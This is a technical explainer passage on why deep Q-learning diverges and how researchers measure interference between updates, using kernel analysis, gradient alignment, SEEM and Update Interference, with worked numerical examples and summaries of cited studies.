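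Yue and colleagues also explain how k(x′, x) can become so large. In a ReLU network without normalisation, the kernel can be largest at extreme inputs far from the training point. In one small network, an update changed the prediction at a distant point about 4.5 times as much as at the trained point. In their diverging runs, the greedy actions moved to the extremes of the allowed range, so the targets came from these distant predictions. Their analysis leaves out target networks, and they do not extend it to agents that keep collecting data, because new transitions disturb the kernel.

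### A condition that guarantees stability

Achiam and colleagues looked for conditions that rule out such growth. Their test is whether the update is a *contraction*. Applied to any two sets of Q-values, a contraction brings them closer together by at least a fixed proportion, where the distance between two sets is the largest difference at any single pair. Repeating the update then leads to the same final values from any starting point, and here those are the optimal Q-values. With a constant kernel, the update is a contraction if two inequalities hold for every pair i:

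αK(i, i)ρ(i) < 1

(1 + γ) × Σ |K(i, j)|ρ(j) < (1 − γ) × K(i, i)ρ(i), where the sum runs over all the other pairs j

Here ρ(i) is the probability of drawing pair i from the replay buffer. The upper inequality stops a pair from overshooting its own target. The lower one compares the influence of all the other pairs with the pair's correction of itself. Bootstrapping weakens that correction to a factor of 1 − γ, because the target moves with the estimates. It also strengthens the influence of the others, because their targets and their estimates can both differ, which gives the factor 1 + γ. (The published theorem allows equality in the lower inequality, but its proof then shows only that the distance does not grow.)

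With γ = 0.99, the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) is 0.01/1.99, or about 0.5 per cent. In each row, the off-diagonal kernels, weighted by how often their pairs appear, must therefore add up to less than about 0.5 per cent of the weighted diagonal entry. Achiam and colleagues call this condition "extremely restrictive". In the example, row B has a diagonal entry of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.8 and 0.6. If the three pairs appear equally often, the off-diagonal total is 140 per cent of the diagonal entry, nearly 280 times the limit.

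Training can converge even when the condition fails. For example, holding the targets fixed removes bootstrapping, which amounts to setting γ to 0 in the condition. Row B still fails, because 1.4 is more than 1. But if training repeatedly samples A, B and C equally often, it converges to estimates of 1.44, 2.40 and 2.08. These are the least-squares fit to the targets of 2.0, 1.7 and 2.5, which two weights cannot match exactly.

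Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often real networks diverge by training DQN variants on 57 Atari games in 336 configurations, three times each. With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 100 in absolute value, so they counted any larger estimate as *soft divergence*. It occurred in 61 per cent of the runs that used plain Q-learning targets. Estimates often exceeded a million, but they typically fell back below 100 and never grew without limit. Runs with soft divergence tended to score worse, although some agents with inflated estimates still ranked actions roughly correctly and played reasonably well.

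The same experiments varied the amount of bootstrapping. A target that adds up n real rewards before using an estimate gives that estimate a weight of γⁿ instead of γ. Plain Q-learning showed soft divergence in 94 per cent of runs with one-step targets and 21 per cent with ten-step targets. It also showed soft divergence more often with larger networks (67 per cent of runs) than with small ones (53 per cent), although the larger networks played better. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable, because they thought a more flexible network would behave more like a table.

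### Pairs missing from the data

Achiam and colleagues list three ways deep Q-learning can fail besides the breakdown of the linear approximation. In overshooting, the approximation holds but the step is large enough to break the contraction. In over-generalisation, the off-diagonal kernel entries are too large. In extrapolation error, the data lack some state-action pairs. For a missing pair, ρ(i) is zero, so the right-hand side of the lower inequality is also zero and no kernel can satisfy it.

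A state-action pair missing from the training data does limited harm if the network generalises little. Its estimate stays near its starting value, and the targets that use it are inaccurate but don't grow without limit. If the network generalises strongly, updates for other pairs change the missing pair's estimate, and no data for that pair correct it. If the estimate becomes slightly too high, it raises the targets of the pairs that lead to it. Training then raises the estimates for those pairs, and generalisation raises the missing pair's estimate further. Achiam and colleagues argue that this loop between over-generalisation and extrapolation error can end in divergence.

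An upward bias is especially harmful because the max in the target selects whichever action has the highest estimate. An agent still acting in its environment may eventually try the overvalued action and collect the missing data, but an agent learning from a fixed dataset cannot. This helps explain why Yue and colleagues found divergence such a pressing problem in that setting. Data are also scarcest at the start of training, when divergence is most likely.

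### Why the data keep shifting

The kernel formula applies to any network, but researchers commonly consider interference a greater problem in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave the usual reasons: successive observations are correlated, the policy keeps changing, and the targets move. They called this "conventional wisdom" and noted that it was difficult to verify in complex settings without an established way to measure interference during training.

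Correlated observations matter because an update to one pair also moves the estimates of similar pairs. An agent that spends a long time in one place makes many updates in roughly the same direction, and no updates from elsewhere counteract them. In the three-pair example, training on A alone ends with Q(B) at 3.1, 1.4 above its target. Sampling all three pairs equally reduces that excess to 0.7.

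The agent uses its Q-values to choose actions, so an update that changes the policy also changes the training data. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an agent whose greedy action is to move left, so that most of its training samples come from the left-hand side. If an update makes moving right the greedy action, most samples then come from the right, and the estimates for the left lose the samples that kept them accurate. Mnih and colleagues warned that such feedback could trap the weights in a poor solution or make them diverge.

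A large replay buffer breaks up runs of similar observations and averages the data over many past policies. In the 2013 experiments, it held the most recent one million frames of a ten-million-frame run. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that the buffer overwrites old transitions whether or not they are important, and that uniform sampling gives every stored transition equal weight.

Replay also has a drawback, because it trains on data from old policies, and such off-policy training is one part of the deadly triad. Sampling some transitions more often than others can make the problem worse. When van Hasselt and colleagues gave increasing priority to transitions with large TD errors, the rate of soft divergence rose from 52 to 77 per cent for plain Q-learning. For *double Q-learning*, which picks the next action with the current network and evaluates it with the target network, the rate rose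 from 2 to 23 per cent.

Target networks keep the targets fixed between refreshes, which breaks the loop that Yue and colleagues describe during that time. In the Atari experiments, the variants that took their next-state values from a target network were the most stable. A variant that used the target network only to choose the next action, and the current network to evaluate it, had soft divergence in 33 per cent of runs.

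The protection ends at each refresh. In the two-state example, a network that fully fits state 1's frozen target multiplies w by 1.8 before every refresh, so the weight still grows without limit, but more slowly. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved convergence for several linear algorithms that otherwise diverge, but they added a penalty on large weights and changed how the target network updates. Their guarantee does not cover ordinary DQN.

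A target network also leaves the kernel unchanged, so an update for A still moves Q(B) by 0.4. If that makes B's estimate worse, the next refresh of the target network copies the error into the targets of every pair that leads to B.

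## How is interference measured from gradients?

To first order, the kernel and the TD errors determine how an update changes other estimates. Researchers can therefore measure interference by comparing gradients at a sample of state-action pairs, without waiting for the agent's score to fall.

### Comparing two gradients

The simplest measure is the kernel value k(y, x), which is 0.8 for pairs A and B of the worked example. It ignores B's target, so it is the same whether an update for A moves B's estimate closer to that target (positive generalisation) or further away (interference). In 2020, Liu and colleagues raised this objection to earlier work that used the kernel to measure generalisation.

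*Gradient alignment* is the inner product of the loss gradients at two pairs, so it depends on the TD errors as well as the gradients of Q. If the loss at each pair is half the squared TD error, with the targets held fixed, its gradient is −δ∇Q. A's loss gradient is then −1.0 × (1, 0) = (−1, 0), and B's is 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.48, 0.36). Their inner product is −0.48. Because it is negative, a small step that lowers the loss at A raises the loss at B, by about 0.48 times the step size. Alignments from different papers may be on different scales. In 2023, Liu and colleagues used the squared error without the half, which would turn −0.48 into −1.92.

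The cosine form divides the alignment by the lengths of the two loss gradients, which are 1 and 0.6 here, and gives −0.8. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) used this cosine in *Stiffness* to study image classifiers. They call a network *stiff* between two examples if a small gradient step on one also lowers the loss on the other. They froze the weights of a partly trained network, computed loss gradients for about 500 images (3,000 for a dataset with 100 classes), and averaged either the cosine or just its sign over pairs of images. The sign was more useful for comparing images from different classes, and the cosine for images from the same class.

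In a Q-network with a squared-error loss, the cosine between the loss gradients of two state-action pairs does not depend on the sizes of their errors. It equals the cosine between the two Q-value gradients, with the sign reversed if the errors have opposite signs. It therefore measures how closely the network couples the two pairs and whether their updates conflict, but not how much the loss will change.

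The next table gives all three measures for A and B with different targets for B. The last two columns show the predicted and actual changes in B's loss after an update for A with step size 0.5. The predicted change is −0.5 times the alignment.

| B's target | B's TD error | Kernel | Alignment | Cosine | Predicted change in B's loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.48 | −0.8 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
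| 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.8 | −0.48 | −0.40 |
| 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.8 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| 2.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | undefined | 0 | +0.08 |

In the last two rows, B's estimate either overshoots or starts exactly right, and the update does harm in both cases. The alignment and cosine are positive when the estimate overshoots, but when it starts exactly right, the alignment is zero and the cosine is undefined.

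The actual change exceeds the prediction by 0.08 in every row because the first-order formula drops a term equal to half the square of the distance B's estimate moves (0.4). This term shrinks with the square of the step size. At a step size of 0.05 it is 0.0008, and the predicted sign for the target of 2.4 is then correct.

Another weakness of the cosine, according to *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), is that it amplifies small gradients and jumps when a gradient reaches zero. If B's TD error were −0.001, the cosine with A would still be −0.8, although the alignment would be only −0.0008. If most TD errors in a sample are small, an average cosine mainly reflects pairs whose losses would barely change to first order.

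### Averaging over many pairs

The average alignment over many pairs depends on whether it includes each pair's alignment with itself. For A, B and C, with B's target back at 1.7, the average is −0.16 without these self-alignments and +0.04 with them. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* argues for including them, because a training step on a whole dataset changes the average loss through all the per-example gradients together. To first order, that change is minus the step size times the squared length of the average gradient, so the average with self-alignments can't be negative. This is a reason to leave them out when measuring interference, because they measure how much an update helps the pair it was made for, which can hide the harm to other pairs.

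Researchers can also group pairs of samples by how far apart they are and average within each group. Fort and colleagues grouped pairs of images by distance in input space and looked for the distance at which average stiffness falls to zero. Bengio and colleagues grouped pairs of Atari states by how many steps separated them in the replay buffer.

Bengio and colleagues also tracked the kernel, even though it doesn't show whether an update helps or harms other estimates. They did so because the loss in reinforcement learning changes as the policy changes, so a trend in alignment may come from the errors and not from the network's internal overlap. They found the kernel more stable during training. To save computation, they took the gradient of only the highest Q-value in each state, which leaves out the coupling between actions in the same state, such as the effect of an update for B on C.

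### The row ratio of an untrained network

To summarise a whole kernel matrix, Achiam and colleagues used the *row ratio*. For pair i in a sample of N pairs, it is

R(i) = (1/N) × Σ |K(i, j)| / K(i, i), where the sum runs over all the other pairs j

In the three-pair example, the row ratios are 0.27 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.20 for C. In a Q-table, every row ratio is zero. The absolute values remove the kernel's sign, so the row ratio measures only how strongly a network couples different pairs relative to how strongly it corrects each one.

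Achiam and colleagues computed row ratios for network designs common in continuous control, where actions are continuous quantities such as the forces at a robot's joints. They took 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator (HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant), choosing every action at random from the extremes of its range. The networks had one to four hidden layers, 32 to 256 units per layer, and ReLU, tanh or sine units. For each design, they averaged over three random sets of starting weights. They did not train the networks, because divergence usually occurs early in training and because theory predicts that the kernel of a very wide network stays constant.

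Row ratios tended to rise with depth and showed no clear relation to width. The diagonal entries, which determine how fast an estimate moves towards its own target, tended to rise with width and fall with depth. ReLU networks commonly had the largest diagonal entries and the largest row ratios, so Achiam and colleagues expected them to learn quickly but generalise aggressively. Sine networks had large diagonal entries and small off-diagonal ones, a combination the researchers called a "sweet spot".

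These comparisons between designs do not show that any of the networks is stable. If the 1,000 pairs made up a whole problem and appeared equally often, the contraction condition with γ = 0.99 would require a row ratio below about five millionths. It is also uncertain how long the measured ratios last once training begins.

### Comparing the intended change with the actual one

Achiam and colleagues also measured how well an update achieves its purpose. For a batch of pairs, they computed the cosine between the actual change in the Q-values and the intended one:

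cos(Q′ − Q, y − Q)

Here Q′ is the vector of Q-values after the update and y is the vector of targets. In a table, one step on an equally weighted batch gives a cosine of 1, because each estimate moves in proportion to its own error. When A, B and C are updated with equal weight, the intended changes are in the ratio 1.0 : −0.6 : 0 and the actual changes are in the ratio 0.52 : 0.20 : −0.36, so the cosine is 0.52. This measure uses the Q-values after a real update, so unlike the kernel and the row ratio, it includes the effects of curvature and the optimiser.

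Achiam and colleagues compared sine and ReLU units in TD3, a form of deep Q-learning for continuous actions in which a second network chooses the action. On simulated robots, TD3 made better-aligned updates with sine units than with ReLU units, as the kernels of the untrained networks had suggested, but it generally performed worse. The researchers had kept settings tuned for ReLU networks, and they speculated that updating the target network faster might help the sine version. Their results support using the kernel to predict how changing the architecture will affect the updates, but not to predict which agent will score higher.

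The measure also covers only the pairs in the batch. Achiam and colleagues' algorithm accepts a step only if this cosine is at least 0.97, but it still diverged occasionally with ReLU networks. Lowering the learning rate stopped the divergence but considerably reduced performance.

### The self-excite eigenvalue

Yue and colleagues designed the *self-excite eigenvalue measure* (SEEM) to predict divergence when a network learns from a fixed dataset. SEEM is the largest eigenvalue of their kernel matrix, which is γ times the kernels between next and trained pairs, minus the kernels among trained pairs. Each eigenvalue gives the rate at which a particular pattern of TD errors grows or shrinks, so a positive SEEM means that at least one pattern grows.

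In the two-state example, the kernel of state 1 with itself is 1 and its kernel with state 2 is 2. Training on state 1 alone reduces the matrix to one number, which is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 when γ is 0.9. At a step size of 0.1, the error therefore grows by 8 per cent per update. If γ were below 0.5, the number would be negative and the error would shrink.

Yue and colleagues tested this dependence on γ by training TD3 agents on stored robot-control data with different discount factors. They computed targets with an undelayed copy of the current network and counted a run as divergent if its estimates passed one million. Larger γ gave larger eigenvalues, and the runs with positive eigenvalues were the ones that diverged. Within a single run, the estimates stayed stable until the eigenvalue surged.

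The kernel grows as the weights grow, so a rise in the eigenvalue may partly result from inflated Q-values, although scaling the matrix cannot change the eigenvalue's sign. Yue and colleagues plotted the eigenvalue of both the raw matrix and a normalised one. In one run on a maze task, the Q-values inflated while the raw eigenvalue stayed low, and only the normalised eigenvalue rose.

Yue and colleagues forecast a collapse at step 605 in a simpler task, where a point moved around a plane by one of eight small steps. Every reward was zero, so every true Q-value was also zero. The dataset held 100 random state-action pairs, and the network had a single hidden layer of 200 ReLU units. Doubling all the weights of such a network roughly quadruples both its outputs and its kernel. Once the Q-values are far larger than the rewards, the kernel therefore grows in proportion to the TD error, so the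 error grows faster in percentage terms as it gets larger. Under plain gradient steps, the inverse of the error then falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a finite time, when the error becomes infinite. They made their forecast by extending this line to zero. They also confirmed a similar law for a network with one more layer, where the inverse must be raised to the power 4/3 to give a straight line.

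The estimates grow more slowly with Adam. Late in divergence, Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate at every step, however large its gradient, so the weights grow linearly. The Q-values of a network with L layers of weights then grow as the L-th power of the number of steps. On the robot-control data, three-layer networks followed the predicted cubic growth. The eigenvalue can indicate whether training will diverge, but how fast it diverges depends on the optimiser.

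Updates can also interfere heavily when the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. With frozen targets, the matrix for A, B and C is −K, whose eigenvalues are 0, −1 and −2. No pattern of errors grows, but an update for A still makes B's estimate worse.

### Costs and limits

An ordinary DQN update needs one backward pass for the average loss of a batch, but computing the kernel, alignment or cosine takes a separate gradient for every sample. Achiam and colleagues' algorithm computes a kernel matrix for each batch and ran more than 50 per cent slower than a standard algorithm, though they thought better code could close much of the gap.

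Measuring interference from gradients can also take too much memory. The Atari network that Bengio and colleagues trained has about 4.8 million weights, so storing the gradients for 1,000 state-action pairs takes 4.8 billion numbers. Comparing every pair of gradients takes nearly half a million inner products, and *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) notes that the computation for pairwise cosines appears to grow with the square of the sample size. For their large Atari experiments, Bengio and colleagues measured the change in loss directly, which requires no individual gradients.

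Most of these measures also assume that the weights move straight along the gradient, which is not true of Adam or RMSProp. The alignment formula is easy to correct in principle. Liu and colleagues derive it by multiplying the loss gradient at the other pair by the actual change in the weights, then replace that change with a plain gradient step. Keeping the actual change would account for the optimiser, but the result would describe a particular update rather than just the two pairs.

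According to Bengio and colleagues, the measure splits into two terms when the optimizer uses momentum: the alignment with the current batch's gradient and the alignment with the running average of past gradients. The running average usually dominates the step, so an alignment computed from the current batch alone could have the wrong sign for the step the network takes.

Their Atari experiments suggest that the choice of optimiser matters. In three games, they recorded how an update for one state changed the loss at states up to 30 steps before or after it. Updates with RMSProp and plain gradient descent slightly increased the loss at some of these neighbours, which they did not see with Adam or momentum. RMSProp also gave an unusually large improvement at the trained state. The networks had different weights by then, so the optimiser's step may not account for the whole difference.

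## How is interference measured from prediction errors, at one update and across training?

The most direct way to find out whether an update did harm is to compute the errors at a set of state-action pairs before and after the update and subtract. The difference includes the effects of curvature and the optimiser, which gradient alignment leaves out. It depends on how error is defined and which pairs are chosen. A training run contains thousands of updates, so researchers also need a way to summarise these differences in a few numbers.

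### Error relative to what?

When the policy π stays fixed, the natural reference is its true value Q^π(s, a), the discounted reward an agent would really collect, on average, by taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The mean squared value error compares the estimates with it:

MSVE = Σ d(s, a) × (Q^π(s, a) − Q(s, a))²

The weights d(s, a) set how much each pair counts. If an update raises this error, it caused more interference than positive generalisation.

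In Q-learning, the true values of the greedy policy change as the policy changes during training. Suppose the corridor's estimates are all correct, and then an update makes moving left the greedy action in cell 3. The agent now moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 and never reaches the goal. The true value of moving right from cell 2 drops from 8.1 to 0, so the estimate of 8.1 becomes 8.1 too high even though it hasn't changed.

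To get a reference that stays put, Liu and colleagues turned in 2020 to the optimal values, written Q∗. Their *optimality residual* is the gap between the optimal values and the true values of the current greedy policy π:

OR = Σ d(s, a) × (Q∗(s, a) − Q^π(s, a))

No policy can beat the optimal one, so the gap is never negative. *Expected interference* is the change in the optimality residual after one update. Q∗ appears both before and after, so it cancels:

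EI = Σ d(s, a) × (Q^π(s, a) before the update − Q^π(s, a) after it)

In the corridor, the update that changed the greedy action in cell 3 has an expected interference of 8.1 at the pair "cell 2, move right". The formula depends on the estimates only through the greedy actions, so an update that distorts every estimate but leaves the ranking of actions intact scores zero. If a later update then changes a greedy action, the formula attributes the whole loss to that later update.

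Researchers can estimate expected interference with rollouts. In a simulator, they run the greedy policies from before and after an update, starting both from the same sampled state-action pairs, and compare the rewards. This can take more simulated steps than training itself. In the 2020 experiments on cart-pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, an episode could last 500 steps and a whole training run lasted 20,000. Running each policy once from 100 pairs to measure a single update could therefore take 100,000 steps.

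The TD error is much cheaper. In a 2019 workshop paper, Liu, Yao and White, in *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Interference in Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed measuring the change in the *Bellman error*, which is the TD error averaged over all the rewards and next states that could follow a pair. The 2020 paper justified this with a bound:

OR ≤ [2/(1 − γ)] × C × average size of the Bellman error

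With γ = 0.99, the factor 2/(1 − γ) is 200. C reflects how often a policy could reach each state relative to how often that state appears in the sample used to compute the Bellman error. If the sample omits a state that some policy can reach, C is infinite and the bound gives no information. Even when C is small, the optimality residual can rise while the Bellman error falls, because a lower Bellman error lowers only the upper bound on the residual.

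Liu and colleagues therefore checked the substitute against rollouts. Changes in squared TD error over 1,000 stored transitions correlated strongly with expected interference in both cart-pole and the Two-Room gridworld, more clearly in cart-pole. They also tried estimating each policy's value separately from stored data and subtracting the estimates. This worked worse because successive policies differ little in value, and the estimates were not accurate enough to detect the difference.

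Liu and colleagues dropped the optimality residual in their 2023 paper. They now wanted to know whether an update undoes what the agent itself is trying to achieve, which for a Q-learning agent is reducing its TD errors.

### How far the TD error can mislead

In the corridor example, a TD error grew although no estimate had become worse. A TD error can grow even when the estimate at that state improves. Raising the estimate at cell 2 from 3 to 5 would move it closer to its true value of 8.1 but further from its target of 3.6.

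Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied the gap between Bellman error and value error for fixed policies. Value errors that neighbouring state-action pairs share mostly cancel in the Bellman error, but random ones do not. With γ = 0.99, if every estimate is too high by 1, the Bellman error is only 0.01. If each estimate is instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the average size of the Bellman error is 1. An average Bellman error of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

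Even this loose connection between Bellman error and value error disappears when the dataset is missing transitions. Suppose state 0 leads to state 1, every reward is zero, γ is 0.9, and the dataset contains only the transition from state 0. Estimates of 90 for state 0 and 100 for state 1 give a Bellman error of zero on the data, but both true values are zero.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained networks to estimate the values of expert policies for simulated robots. One method minimised the Bellman error directly, while another repeatedly fitted the network to targets from a frozen copy, much as a DQN does. On humanoid robot data from a noisy version of the expert, the direct method reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, compared with 484 for the frozen-copy method. But its value error was about six times as large, at 0.63 of the average true value compared with 0.10.

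The loss measured against the frozen copy of the network predicted value error no better than the Bellman error did, so a target network does not solve the problem. Bellman error and value error did correlate strongly when the data came from the policy itself and the comparison stayed within one training method. Comparing TD errors between updates of one agent is therefore safer than comparing them between agents that learn by different rules. However, Fujimoto and colleagues tested the level of the error after training, not its change after a single update.

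### Deep Q-iteration

In an ordinary DQN, the Q-values and the agent's behaviour both change at nearly every step. If the TD errors rise, the cause may be the last update, a different greedy action in the target, or data from a part of the environment the agent has just started to visit. In 2023, Liu and colleagues removed some of these causes with a modified algorithm called *Deep Q-iteration*.

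The algorithm divides training into iterations of a fixed length (100, 200 or 400 steps in the experiments). At the start of iteration k, it saves a copy of the network, Q_k, and fixes the policy π_k, which picks the greedy action under Q_k. During the iteration, the agent follows π_k with occasional random actions, stores its transitions, and trains the network on batches from the replay buffer.

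With a target network, the target is r + γ max Q_k(s′, a′). Without one, it is r + γQ(s′, π_k(s′)), so the next action stays fixed but the current network computes its value. The version with a target network differs from a DQN only in how the agent chooses actions, since a DQN agent acts on its latest Q-values.

Within an iteration, the network therefore has a single prediction problem. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) relied on a similar simplification when it compared TD errors between segments of a game while the target network stayed fixed. The measure also works on a DQN, and the Alberta group applied it to one in the Two-Room gridworld, but their main experiments cover only Deep Q-iteration, so they provide less evidence about agents whose behaviour shifts at every step.

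### One pair, then one update

The measure starts with a single pair. Its *Accuracy Change* is the squared expected TD error after the update minus the same quantity before it:

Accuracy Change(s, a) = (average δ at (s, a), new weights)² − (average δ at (s, a), old weights)²

A positive value means interference at that pair. The next level, *Update Interference*, averages over many pairs and replaces a negative result with zero:

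Update Interference = max(average Accuracy Change, 0)

The three-pair example from the earlier sections shows how the averaging works. The update is again for A alone, with a step size of 0.5 and fixed targets.

| Pair | Squared TD error before | Squared TD error after | Accuracy Change | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.36 | 1.00 | +0.64 | +0.48 |
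| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.42 | −0.04 | −0.17 |

The first-order estimate from gradient alignment gives a rise of 0.48 at B, but the actual rise is 0.64. For a linear Q-function with fixed targets, this estimate omits a term that is never negative, so it understates harm and overstates improvement.

The average over the three pairs falls by about 0.04, so Update Interference is zero, even though B's squared error nearly tripled. If the evaluation set leaves out A, the average rises by (0.64 + 0)/2 = 0.32, and the same update counts as substantial interference. With just A and B in the set, the average rises only if A makes up less than about 46 per cent of the sample.

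Update Interference is a net figure, so it falls when positive generalisation, or just the progress at the trained pair, outweighs the harm. It is useful for judging whether the agent's knowledge as a whole got better or worse, but it is a poor guide to how much damage individual estimates suffered.

The problem is worst when the evaluation set is the training batch. With fixed targets, a small enough plain gradient step always lowers the average squared error on its own batch, so Update Interference is always zero. If the batch contains A, B and C equally, one step increases the error at B and C but still lowers the average by 0.04. Update Interference on the training batch can be positive only for other reasons, such as a step that is too large, momentum from earlier batches, or targets that move with the weights.

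### Replacing expected errors with sampled ones

Accuracy Change requires the average TD error at a pair, over every reward and next state that could follow it. A buffer usually holds just one outcome for each pair. Squaring the sampled errors and then averaging gives a different quantity:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of the target

The extra term comes from the spread in the target, because δ is the target minus Q(s, a), and Q(s, a) is the same whatever happens next. Suppose a state-action pair has no reward and leads with equal chance to a next state worth 10 or one worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the target is 9 or 0, and the correct estimate is the average, 4.5. At that estimate, the average TD error is zero, but the squared TD error is 20.25 for either outcome.

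Interference is a difference between two such averages, so the variance cancels if it is the same before and after the update. With a target network it is the same, because the update does not change the network that supplies the targets. If the estimate moves from 4.5 to 5, the squared average error rises from 0 to 0.25, and the average squared error rises by the same amount, from 20.25 to 20.50. In a deterministic environment the variance is zero, because the policy is fixed and each state-action pair has only one possible target.

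In a random environment without a target network, the cancellation is only approximate. Liu and colleagues expect a single update to change the variance very little, and expect the remaining changes to shrink further when averaged over many pairs. This is plausible, but the change in variance can be large at a single pair. Suppose the same update also raises the better next state from 10 to 10.5. The square of the average TD error at the pair rises by only 0.08, while the average squared TD error rises by 2.15. The sampled measure would be almost 30 times the true change at that pair, and only opposite changes at other pairs could offset the difference in the average.

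### Choosing the evaluation set

The 2019 paper computed its measure on the latest 1,000 transitions, in the hope that they resembled what the current policy would encounter. In 2020, Liu and colleagues compared this choice with two others:

- A *reservoir* approximates a uniform sample of everything the agent has ever experienced. The store fills up with the first 1,000 transitions. After that, the nth transition enters with probability 1,000/n and replaces a random older one.
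- A *discounted* sample uses the same reservoir but weights each transition by (1 − γ)γ^t, where t is the number of steps since its episode began.

All three performed similarly when compared with rollouts, and the reservoir seemed the most effective. The 2023 experiments used a reservoir of 1,000 transitions.

The choice matters much more when the data arrive in blocks. In the 2020 Two-Room experiment, the agent spent 10,000 steps in room one and then 70,000 in room two. After the first 1,000 steps in room two, a store of the latest 1,000 transitions would hold nothing from room one, so the measure would miss any damage to room one's values. At the end of the 70,000 steps, a reservoir of 1,000 would still hold about 125 transitions from room one, but they would make up only an eighth of the average. If an update increased the errors in room one and reduced them in room two, the average rise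 in room one would have to be more than seven times the average fall in room two to give a positive result.

Many old transitions, however, come from early, poor policies, in states that a competent agent rarely visits again, so losing accuracy there may do no harm. A recent sample tests the estimates the agent is using now, while a reservoir also tests those it has stopped using.

The evaluation set can also leave out the trained state. Bengio and colleagues excluded it from their main plot of how Q-learning updates affect neighbouring Atari states, because the improvement at that state was so large that it would have hidden the effects on its neighbours.

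Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, make a related objection to accuracy-based measures in general, which is that a single accuracy figure mixes the benefits of new learning with the loss of old knowledge. They propose a measure that uses no correct answers. The learner predicts future data, trains on some of those predictions, and then predicts again. Its own predictions contain no information that is new to it, so if training on them systematically changes what it predicts, it must have lost information.

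An exact Bayesian learner, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, scores zero on this measure. Over ten runs of a DQN learning cart-pole, the score rose and fell with the TD loss. Sanati and colleagues interpret this as the agent discarding old information to make room for new, but the similar curves do not establish that discarding the old information serves that purpose.

Unlike Update Interference, their measure counts losing a wrong belief as forgetting, just as it does losing a correct one. An update that erases a badly mistaken estimate could therefore score as forgetting on their measure and as improvement on Update Interference.

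### From single updates to a whole run

Averaging the signed interference values from thousands of updates is a poor way to summarise them, as Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2020, because improvements cancel harm. An agent whose policy keeps collapsing and recovering can have the same average as one whose policy never changes.

They used two statistics instead. *Expected tail interference* is the mean of the largest 10 per cent of the values in a period of training. *Interference Dispersion* is the interquartile range, the 75th percentile minus the 25th. The table shows both for three invented runs of 1,000 updates, each of whose values average zero.

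| Expected interference at the 1,000 updates | Mean | Expected tail interference | Interference Dispersion | Mean with negative values set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at every update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.09 at half of them, −0.09 at the other half | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| +0.09 at 100 of them, −0.01 at the other 900 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.009 |

Expected tail interference distinguishes the quiet run from the other two but gives those two the same score. Interference Dispersion distinguishes them because the oscillating run swings throughout training, while the run with 100 harmful updates improves slightly nearly all the time. Dispersion alone would miss those 100 updates because it uses the interquartile range, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the data. In the Two-Room gridworld, Dispersion was close to zero, and Liu and colleagues did not report its correlations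 there.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) had already applied both statistics to agents' scores before the 2020 paper. It used the mean of the worst tail, which finance calls conditional value at risk, to measure rare collapses, and the interquartile range to measure ordinary variability. The worst tail is the low end for scores but the high end for interference. The paper avoided the standard deviation because scores during training are often far from bell-shaped, with one cluster near the starting level and another near the final level.

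A per-update measure can also show how much interference comes from each part of a network. In cart-pole, Liu and colleagues updated the hidden layers and the output layer in separate steps and measured expected interference after each. Expected tail interference was about 5 for the hidden layers and 18 for the output layer. When they reduced the output layer's learning rate, its expected tail interference was still about 14, compared with 4 for the hidden layers.

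The 2023 measure handles the signs differently. Update Interference has already replaced negative values with zero, so a later improvement cannot cancel an earlier loss. Two further levels complete it:

Iteration Interference(k) = average Update Interference over the steps of iteration k

Interference Across Iterations = mean of the largest 10 per cent of the Iteration Interference values

Only the last level averages over the tail, because a few very bad iterations can destabilise learning and an average over the whole run would dilute them. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues ran 400 iterations and averaged the worst 20 of the last 200. Each of those 20 iterations therefore has a weight of 1/20, compared with 1/200 in a plain average of the last 200.

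Within an iteration, however, the 2023 measure still takes a plain average, so one update with an interference of 2 in an iteration of 200 steps adds 0.01 to that iteration's figure. The measure is therefore better at detecting stretches of training with repeated harm than at detecting one destructive update, which expected tail interference would be more likely to reveal.

### The measuring procedure and its cost

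The full procedure for Deep Q-iteration runs alongside training:

1. Keep an evaluation buffer separate from the replay buffer, and offer every new transition to both. The evaluation buffer is a reservoir, so it retains some old transitions after the replay buffer has overwritten them.
2. At the start of each iteration, copy the network and fix the policy.
3. At each step, let the agent act, then update the weights on a batch from the replay buffer.
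4. Draw a set of transitions from the evaluation buffer and compute their squared TD errors with the old and the new weights. Average the differences, and record zero if the average is negative.
5. At the end of each iteration, average the recorded values.
6. At the end of the run, take the mean of the highest 10 per cent of the iteration averages.

Step 4 needs only forward passes, in which the network computes its outputs. A target network keeps the targets fixed for the whole iteration, so the program can compute them once and reuse them.

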